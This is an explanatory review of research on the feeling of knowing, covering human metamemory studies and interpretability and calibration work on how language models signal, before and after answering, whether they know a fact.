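Familiar wording in a question can also produce a feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, people quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. Practising a problem teaches the answer but also makes the numbers in it familiar, so Reder and Ritter separated the two effects by varying how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw parts of them. Exposure to the parts predicted the judgements better than knowledge of the answer did.

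In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe similarly found that feeling of knowing and recall can change independently. They tested people on pairs of words, using the first word as the cue for recalling the second. People had rated half of the cues for pleasantness beforehand, which made those cues more familiar. This raised their feeling of knowing but did not help them recall the second word. Some people had also produced the second word themselves during study instead of reading it, which improved their recall without affecting their feeling of knowing.

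These results are hard to explain with the accessibility account. Reder had also found that people can judge whether they know an answer faster than they can retrieve it, so the judgement can't depend on a finished search. Koriat replied that a familiar question may quickly bring more associations to mind, in which case familiarity works through accessibility. For example, someone may feel that they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark.

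Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, later proposed that each account is right about a different stage. The familiarity of the question affects confidence early, and what comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough to prompt a search. If they are right, a person may dismiss an unfamiliar question without finding out what a search would have produced.

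### Effort in eyewitness statements

Once a person has an answer, how easily it came to mind can help them judge whether it is correct. This matters for witnesses to a crime, because an honest witness can be wrong and listeners are poor at telling when. Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza (2018), in *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy*, interviewed people about a simulated crime and searched the transcripts for signs of effort, such as pauses, hedges like "I think" and "maybe", and fillers like "well" and "uhm". They scored each stated detail separately because most testimony mixes true and false details.

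In two studies, witnesses showed more signs of effort in incorrect statements than in correct ones, and the relationship was strong. The witnesses' confidence also predicted accuracy, but it added nothing once the analysis included signs of effort. This fits the idea that people base their confidence on how hard it was to remember.

In a replication at Stockholm University, 22 students watched a one-minute film of a stabbing at a bus stop and answered questions about it. Pauses and hedges again predicted which statements were wrong, but this time confidence added some information beyond them. These signs of effort accounted for about 57% of the relation between confidence and accuracy. Pauses of more than two seconds, before or during an answer, predicted accuracy better than the exact time a student took to begin. People often keep retrieving a memory while describing it, so timing only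 the start of an answer misses some of the effort.

### When something else causes the ease

If people treat ease as a sign of truth, making a wrong answer easier to retrieve should make them more confident in it. Kelley and Lindsay tested this in 1993. Before a general-knowledge test, they showed people possible answers to some of the questions. Some were correct, some were wrong but related to the question (as Sydney would be for the capital of Australia), and some were wrong and unrelated. On the test, people were faster and more confident when they gave answers they had already seen, whether the answers were right or wrong.

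Psychologists call this misattribution. The answer came to mind easily because people had read it earlier, but they took the ease as a sign that they knew the answer. This result comes from changing the ease directly, so it is better evidence that ease causes confidence than the correlations in Koriat's experiments and the eyewitness studies.

People can discount how easily an answer comes to mind when they recognise the cause, although knowing in general that ease affects judgement may not be enough. The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) describes experiments in which Jacoby and Kelley asked people to solve anagrams such as *fscar* and rate how difficult others would find them. Some people had first read the solutions to half of the anagrams. They solved those anagrams faster and rated them as easier for others, even though others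 would not have seen the solutions.

In follow-up experiments, people still rated the anagrams from the list as easier after the researchers told them about this effect. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also asked them whether they recognised each solution from the list, which gave them a specific reason to distrust how easy a particular anagram felt.

Bernstein (2005) describes research that found a similar pattern in memory for words. The researchers presented a word again as a prime, which made it seem more familiar. People attributed this familiarity to the prime if they were aware of it, and to the earlier training if they were not. Recall-to-reject had the same effect as awareness of the prime in Dodson and Schacter's experiments with repeated test words, where students who remembered a word's first appearance in the test knew why it seemed familiar.

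People who discount how easy an anagram felt cannot work out how hard it would have seemed without the list, so they need something else to judge by, such as the rule that anagrams of rare words are difficult. In a test of such rules, some people saw each solution just before its anagram, so they had no experience of solving it to go on. Their ratings were poor predictors of how long other people took to solve the anagrams, even worse than the ratings of people whose sense of difficulty had been distorted by the list. A biased feeling of ease can still contain useful information, and people who ignore it completely may judge less well.

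### Ease compared with what one expects

The same amount of effort can seem like a lot or a little, depending on what came before. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes how Pansky and Goldsmith tested this with 30 multiple-choice questions. Half the participants started with ten very hard questions, and the rest started with ten very easy ones. Everyone then answered the same 20 questions of medium difficulty. They chose an answer, rated their confidence in it, and decided whether to submit it for points, with a penalty for wrong answers.

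One group answered ten very hard questions before the medium ones, and the other answered ten easy ones first. The groups did about equally well on the medium questions, with 55% correct after the hard start and 52% after the easy one, but average confidence was 64% in the first group and 52% in the second. The medium answers seemed to come easily after the very hard questions and to take effort after the easy ones.

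People who started with hard questions also submitted more of their answers to the medium questions (50%) than those who started with easy ones (30%). Pansky and Goldsmith found no clear difference in how confident the two groups needed to be to submit an answer. The opening questions therefore seem to have affected monitoring, which in turn affected control. Portnoy and Pansky, in *Metacognitive Effects of Initial Question Difficulty on Subsequent Eyewitness Memory Performance*, found the same pattern when people answered questions about an event they had witnessed.

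An easy start can instead raise confidence when people judge how they did on a run of questions. In *The effect of question order on evaluations of test performance*, people took a 100-question test and, after every ten questions, estimated how well they had done on those ten. Their estimates were more optimistic when the test went from easy to hard than when it went from hard to easy, although their scores did not differ significantly. A good start may affect judgements about a run of questions more than judgements about whether a single answer is right. A hard start therefore doesn't reliably make people more confident about everything that follows.

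### When ease is good evidence

Ease of retrieval is good evidence that a memory is correct when most of what comes to mind is correct. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, gives the example of a person who studies 100 words and later reports 30, of which 27 are right. The person remembered only 27% of the list, but 90% of the words that came to mind were on it, so the fact that a word came to mind is a good reason to think it was on the list.

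People with better memories should therefore also be better at judging them. In the experiment with four-letter strings, the 16 students who recognised the most strings scored 0.67 for how well their ratings predicted recognition, and the other 14 scored 0.40. The letters that came to mind were a more reliable guide for the better group, so they did not need any special insight into their memories to make better predictions.

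The relation between confidence and accuracy can reverse on questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. In two studies from the 1970s, Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in English with pairs from unrelated languages. In the first, people did better than chance and were more confident when they were right. For the second, he included many items on which people tended to choose the wrong translation, and on those items they were more confident when they were wrong.

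A simple calculation shows how this affects AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Suppose the score has only two values, "easy" and "hard", and that a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong answers come easily. Counting ties as half, as before:

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

If 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones come to mind easily, ease predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.7. If people have recently read the wrong answers, and 70% of those now come easily too, the AUROC falls to 0.5 and ease no longer helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones. If instead the questions are deceptive and 90% of wrong answers come easily, the AUROC falls to 0.4, and people would do better to trust the answers that took effort.

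The choice of questions can also make people's self-knowledge look better than it is. Koriat points out that if a test consists only of fairly easy questions, the feeling of knowing may hardly predict which ones people get right. Adding nearly impossible questions, such as the maiden name of Columbus's grandmother, would make the prediction look almost perfect. People would correctly say they did not know those answers, but they would be no better at judging the original questions.

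To be a useful guide, ease of retrieval also has to be related to what the person is judging. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) agree that people who retrieve something quickly now will often retrieve it quickly later. They studied tasks where this does not hold, so people who rely on present ease mispredict what they will remember.

The critical lures in the word-list experiments probably meet the conditions for a misleading signal. If each word on the list activates *sleep*, as activation-monitoring theory holds, then *sleep* comes to mind easily although nobody said it. This ease is hard to discount because no single earlier event explains it, whereas someone who solved an anagram quickly can remember having read its solution. The ease comes from the whole list, and the person is trying to remember whether they heard the word in that same list.

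Repetition can strengthen a false memory, since retrieving something once usually makes it easier to retrieve again. This may be why the recall test strengthened false memories in Roediger and McDermott's students. In a later study of eyewitness memory, repetition made people more confident in their incorrect memories, though pauses and hedges still helped to identify them.

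## How models judge in advance whether they know something

People often feel that they know an answer before they have recalled it, partly because the question seems familiar. Language models also produce signals about whether they know an answer before they give one. When a model finishes reading a name, its hidden state already differs depending on whether the model can recall facts about that name. A researcher can also ask a model whether it can answer a question and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

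### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for name recognition in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

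They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each direction *d* is called a feature, *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. For any one token, *a* is zero for most features. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories.

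The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later tested the two features from Gemma 2 2B on 800 names not used to select them. In separating known names from unknown ones, the known-name feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name feature 0.745. These figures don't show how well the features separate right answers from wrong ones, since a model can recognize a name and still lack the fact in question.

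Recognition may start earlier in the model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) studied 200 entities and found neurons, mostly in early layers, that respond selectively to one of them. Suppressing those neurons made the model unable to answer questions about that entity in particular.

### Turning the features up and down

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by using steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

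Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but invented an answer when the researchers turned up the known-name feature. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

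The autoencoder came from the base model, which had only learned to continue text. Google later taught the chat version to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training made use of a recognition signal that already existed in the base model.

The features also affected recall itself. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the parts that extract facts about it. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's proposal that people search their memory only if a question seems familiar enough. The model may similarly do less of a search when a name registers as unfamiliar.

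Gemma 2 2B was worse at reporting whether it knew a name. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

They also looked for a feature that predicts errors when the model does answer. In the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, one feature, measured just before the answer began, separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

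### A refusal that recognition switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "pickleball", but when they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology for finding no record of such a person.

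The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates them, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names further activate them and appear to be active by default whenever a name comes up. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the tendency to decline, and the model answers "Basketball".

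To test this, the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a reply such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

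People make a comparable error when familiar words in a question raise their feeling of knowing without helping them recall the answer. But psychologists produced this effect through ordinary exposure to the words, while the Anthropic researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary. Their account is also incomplete, because turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

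### Whether models normally rely on these features

Steering a model by making a large change to a hidden state may trigger computations that ordinary questions never do. Steering therefore shows that a feature can change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Che and Li tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

Strongly turning up the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names, which confirmed that strong steering works. On another 400 questions, the feature was changed only at the end of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

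Che and Li also swapped feature values between questions in 148 pairs, each pairing a question about a known name with one about an unknown name. The model abstained about 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the question about the known name reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

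The whole hidden state holds much more of the relevant information than the known-name feature does. The model answers questions more accurately when they call something by a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than by a rare one, such as "BFP4F". The difference was 11.2 percentage points across 500 such pairs. Copying the entire hidden state from the end of the common name recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

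Finally, they used the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown names as a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%, which may be because other parts of the model compensate. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Both models clearly encode whether a name is familiar, and this affects whether they abstain. But the single features that Ferrando and colleagues found are probably better indicators of familiarity than causes of abstention.

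### Invented names and terms

Models also often fail to abstain when a name is certain to be unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those that never appear in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing over two trillion tokens. Any information a model gives about one of these is a hallucination.

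Six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether an invented term exists and 33.4% of questions about what one means. Across all questions, rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives hallucination rates for a smaller set of invented terms and includes some other models.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
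|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 4% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, rejected nearly all of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. This looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring, since the model can reject a term when asked directly whether it exists. But asking directly did not help with invented names of events, places and works, where the model hallucinated on 29% of questions of each kind.

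Low rates can also reflect general caution. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Larger models did not always do better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often do abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. If so, the evidence comes from the web rather than from the model's own memory.

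How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 15 kinds of facts about made-up subjects. For some kinds, one simple formula can turn the hidden state for a subject into something close to the hidden state for the answer. An example is the constellation a star belongs to, where a model can easily produce "Scorpius" for a star that does not exist. The better such a formula worked, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. This fits Koriat's finding that people feel more sure they know an answer when more information comes to mind, even if that information is wrong. However, the result from the models is only a correlation, and some kinds of fact have fewer likely answers to guess from.

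Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models mostly said they did not know obscure names, while others always wrote a confident biography. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

### Asking a model whether it can answer

Recognising a name does not tell a model whether it knows a particular fact. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a judgement about the whole question. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

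J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, *J* is 0.75. The researchers separately recorded whether the model answered the question correctly, and used AUROC to measure how well *J* predicted this. If *J* above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model can err by saying yes to a question it gets wrong, which Fu and colleagues call an illusion, or no to one it would get right, which they call an omission.

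They used causal tracing to find where this judgement forms. They corrupted the representation of the question's subject, which disturbs the judgement, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the model had the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six wordings of the question. Earlier research with the same method placed the recall of facts about one third of the way through.

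This suggests that the judgement comes after recall. However, the figure for facts comes from different models, and models may determine any yes-or-no answer in late layers. Fu and colleagues also caution that the location depends on the prompt and on how researchers intervene.

### When a model learns new facts

If *J* came directly from what a model knows, it should change as soon as the model learns something. Fu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven models (training them further on a smaller set of examples), first to answer factual questions and then to judge whether they could answer.

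| Model | Correct answers, before → after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
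| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Every model answered more questions correctly after learning facts, but the AUROC fell in six of the seven. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost all of its ability to judge in advance whether it knew an answer. The two smallest models had almost no such ability before learning the facts, and the AUROC of the other three fell by only 0.026 to 0.042.

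The AUROC can fall even if *J* stays the same. Suppose a model gets six questions right, each with a *J* of 0.8, and four wrong, each with a *J* of 0.3, so its AUROC is 1. If it then learns the answers to three of the four but its scores do not change, those three correct answers tie with the remaining error at 0.3, and the AUROC drops to 0.83.

In the main experiment, *J* got worse in a different way. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but its AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, because the model now predicted that it could answer almost every question. On 1,000 questions it had not trained on, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6% and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519, so the training had damaged some of the model's existing knowledge as well as its judgement. The size of the effect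 depends on the training run. In three further runs with somewhat different settings, AUROC on the untrained questions was between 0.62 and 0.64.

MEMIT, a method that edits facts directly in the weights, had a smaller effect. After Fu and colleagues used it to change 200 facts, accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64% and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

A model may still store some of the knowledge it seems to have lost. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on different mixtures of facts the models already knew and facts they did not. The more unknown facts in the mixture, the more false answers the models gave to other questions. Llama's accuracy was 33.3% after training only on known facts and 17.8% after training only on unknown ones. Changing a single feature in the latter version raised its accuracy to as much as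 23.8%. Across the three models, the version trained only on known facts could also give 72% to 87% of the answers recovered this way. Training on new facts seems to have blocked access to some old ones without erasing them. A useful feeling of knowing would therefore have to track what a model can retrieve now, not only what it has stored.

### Training the judgement along with the facts

Fu and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages, using one small set of added weights for knowledge and another for the judgement.

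1. They teach the facts by correcting the model's own answers. The model might write that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was Charlotte Brontë, "because she wrote English classics". They replace only the name with "Jane Austen" and train only on that name, leaving the rest as the model wrote it. They save copies of the model as it learns.

2. They train the judgement on all of these copies. The right reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?" may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the model cannot simply memorise which questions are easy.

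3. They train the judgement and the response together. The model reasons briefly, says yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It gets 2 points for saying yes and answering correctly, and loses 2 for saying yes and answering wrongly when it did not know the answer. A "no" with a valid explanation earns half a point if the model did not know the answer, but a "no" costs a point if it did.

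The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions it had not trained on.

| Stage | Correct answers | AUROC | Said yes when wrong | Said no when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After teaching facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After training the judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After training judgement and response together | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

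Correcting the model's own answers avoided the loss of accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning caused, but it still weakened the model's judgement of whether it knew an answer. Most of the improvement came from training that judgement directly. Even then, the model classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer. EliCal, an existing method that trains models to express calibrated confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the model before it learned any new facts, although accuracy fell to 62.2%. The remedy therefore mainly preserves the judgement after an update rather than improving it in general.

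The judgement also has to be retrained as the model learns new facts. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained the judgement only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third, and the share of wrong answers for which the model had said yes, it knew the answer, rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained the judgement after each batch, the AUROC stayed near 0.80. The training did not work in Llama 2, where the AUROC stayed at 0.5 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

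To test whether the score could be used to decide when Qwen3-8B should answer, they varied the minimum *J* required for an answer. Before the remedy, raising this threshold barely changed how accurate the model's answers were. After they trained the judgement, raising it made the answers more accurate. After the third stage, *J* was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold made little difference. The model answered fewer questions but got more of them right.

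### What raises the score

Fu and colleagues also tested what affects the trained judgement in Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average *J* was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when they were nearly always the same. The model therefore rated questions with a consistent wrong answer much like questions it could answer correctly.

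Text placed before a question also had a large effect on *J*. Across 1,460 questions, unrelated words lowered the average *J* from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose from 41% to 42%. Related but false sentences raised *J* to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 40%. Similarly, people in Kelley and Lindsay's experiment became more confident in wrong answers they had recently read.

Other context improved the judgement. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.60 when the model had only the question and 0.91 when it also had its full reasoning, though by then it was assessing a solution it had already worked out.

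Fu and colleagues do not claim that the model judges its knowledge through a human-like process. They trained the score on whether answers were correct, not on the cues that people use. They also did not run the same tests on the model before this training, so they cannot tell whether the training made *J* sensitive to these cues or *J* already was.

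## What a model's confidence in its answer is based on

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer it has written in two ways. They can calculate the probability the model assigned to the words in the answer, which is the closest counterpart to retrieval fluency, or they can ask the model how sure it is. Its reply might only reflect that probability, or it might come from a separate evaluation of the answer.

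### Token log-probability as a measure of fluency

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. To score a whole answer, researchers often average the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score = (1/L) Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

*L* is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −0.22 and −0.69, so the score, which is their average, is −0.46. Dividing by *L* stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a lower overall probability (0.16 rather than 0.40) but the same score.

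Cacioli calls this score "a fluency measure". Like ease of retrieval in people, it comes from producing the answer, not from checking it. A strong association can therefore give a wrong answer a high score, and unusual wording can give a correct answer a low one.

The resemblance has limits. People usually take longer over an answer that comes less easily, but a model runs through the same layers for every token, so an improbable token takes no longer than a probable one. People also feel how easily an answer comes and base their confidence on that feeling, but the score is a number researchers calculate from the model's output, and the model may not use the same information when asked how sure it is.

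### How much the score reveals

Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens), for a total of 224,000 answers. At a temperature of 1, the score separated correct answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85.

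Cacioli also calculated what share of the uncertainty about an answer the score removes:

share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

*H* is the entropy of correctness, or how uncertain one is, before seeing an answer's score, about whether the answer is right. *H* is 1 bit if the model is right half the time, and lower if the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *I* is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the score reduces that uncertainty. A share of 0 means that the score removes none of the uncertainty, and a share of 1 means that it removes all of it.

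Suppose a model is right half the time, and half of its answers get a high score. If it is right on 75% of the high-scoring answers and 25% of the others, the share is 0.19. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the share is 0.53.

| Model | Correct (TriviaQA) | AUROC (TriviaQA) | Share (TriviaQA) | Share (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 48% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
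| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 63% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Even for the base version of Llama 3, the score left 70% of the uncertainty about whether its TriviaQA answers were correct. The score is still useful for choosing which answers to trust. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of each model's answers would raise accuracy from 48% to 74% for base Llama 3 and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2.

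These figures come from the corrected July 2026 version. Earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative scores. Cacioli withdrew this finding because the automatic marking had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences. Compared with human marking, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%, and its share fell from the highest of the four to the third. More accurate models still tend to have less informative scores on TriviaQA, but not on Natural Questions. Some marking errors remain, so small differences between the models may not be real.

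The score was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 made the models less accurate, but in three of them it hardly changed how informative the score was. A model's accuracy can therefore vary separately from how well its score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as accuracy and monitoring do in people.

### Two accounts of stated confidence

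People who use a chatbot often can't see its token probabilities, so they ask it for verbal confidence, which is a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". On the readout account, verbal confidence reports the same signal that selected the answer, so it is a report of fluency. On the evaluation account, the model judges how well the finished answer fits the question, using partly different information. Neuroscientists have a similar debate about confidence in human decisions, and they call the two accounts first-order and second-order.

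In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested the two accounts mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They collected the model's answers to TriviaQA questions, then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

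The line break comes after the answer but before the request for a rating. Each position in the text can use information only from earlier positions, so the hidden state at the line break can't be affected by the request. If that state determines the rating, the model must have formed its confidence before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first tested this with steering. They took the average hidden state for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this difference to the hidden state at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon where the model gives its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the position just before the answer, where the model predicts the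 answer's first token.

Next they used causal tracing. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, and the model's confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at only the line break, in one layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the state at the next token recovered none. One would expect only partial recovery if the model also uses other routes, because the damaged answer still affected every other position.

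Kumaran and colleagues swapped the states at the line break between questions to check whether they held the model's confidence in its answer or the content of the answer. Inserting a state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, which suggests that the states carried largely confidence.

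Finally, they blocked attention between positions to find the route the information takes. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, they found the following:

1. In layers 22 to 28, the line break draws on the answer. Blocking this changed about 20% of the ratings.
2. In layers 30 to 36, the final colon draws on the line break. Blocking this changed about 21%.
3. The final colon draws little on the question and answer directly. Blocking this changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position.

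With the longer prompt, blocking the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. But blocking every later position from the line break changed about 20% of the ratings.

These experiments show when the model forms its confidence and where it stores it. To find out what the confidence is based on, Kumaran and colleagues compared the ratings with six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, such as the average and the lowest. Together these explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Both this result and the lack of any effect just before the answer are hard to reconcile with the readout account.

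But the average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, predicted which answers were correct slightly better than the model's ratings did, so a separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The ratings were also somewhat unstable. When the model rated the same questions in two different prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variation in the other. Some of the variation in the ratings that log-probability failed to explain may therefore be noise or a response to the prompt.

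The main results held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B. Magistral reasons in writing before it answers, and its confidence was also present in the last part of that reasoning, so disrupting the state at the line break alone made no difference.

### Noticing an error after committing to it

Suppose a model is asked which city Barack Obama was born in. It gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.5 and "Honolulu" 0.4, so it answers "Chicago". If its confidence only repeats these probabilities, it can report that it is unsure, but it must still rate "Chicago" above "Honolulu", because it chose the answer with the higher probability. It would also be equally confident in a wrong answer and a right answer if both had a probability of 0.9.

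If the model instead evaluates its finished answer separately, it might reject that answer and favour "Honolulu". Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. A person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most probable token, and rated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer again and judged whether it was correct. It missed most of its errors, but it rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its correct ones.

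Among wrong answers, log-probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), although the readout account predicts that it would reject those with low log-probabilities. The confidence the model had stated earlier did predict which ones it would reject (0.74), and a probe of the hidden state at the line break predicted this much better (0.96).

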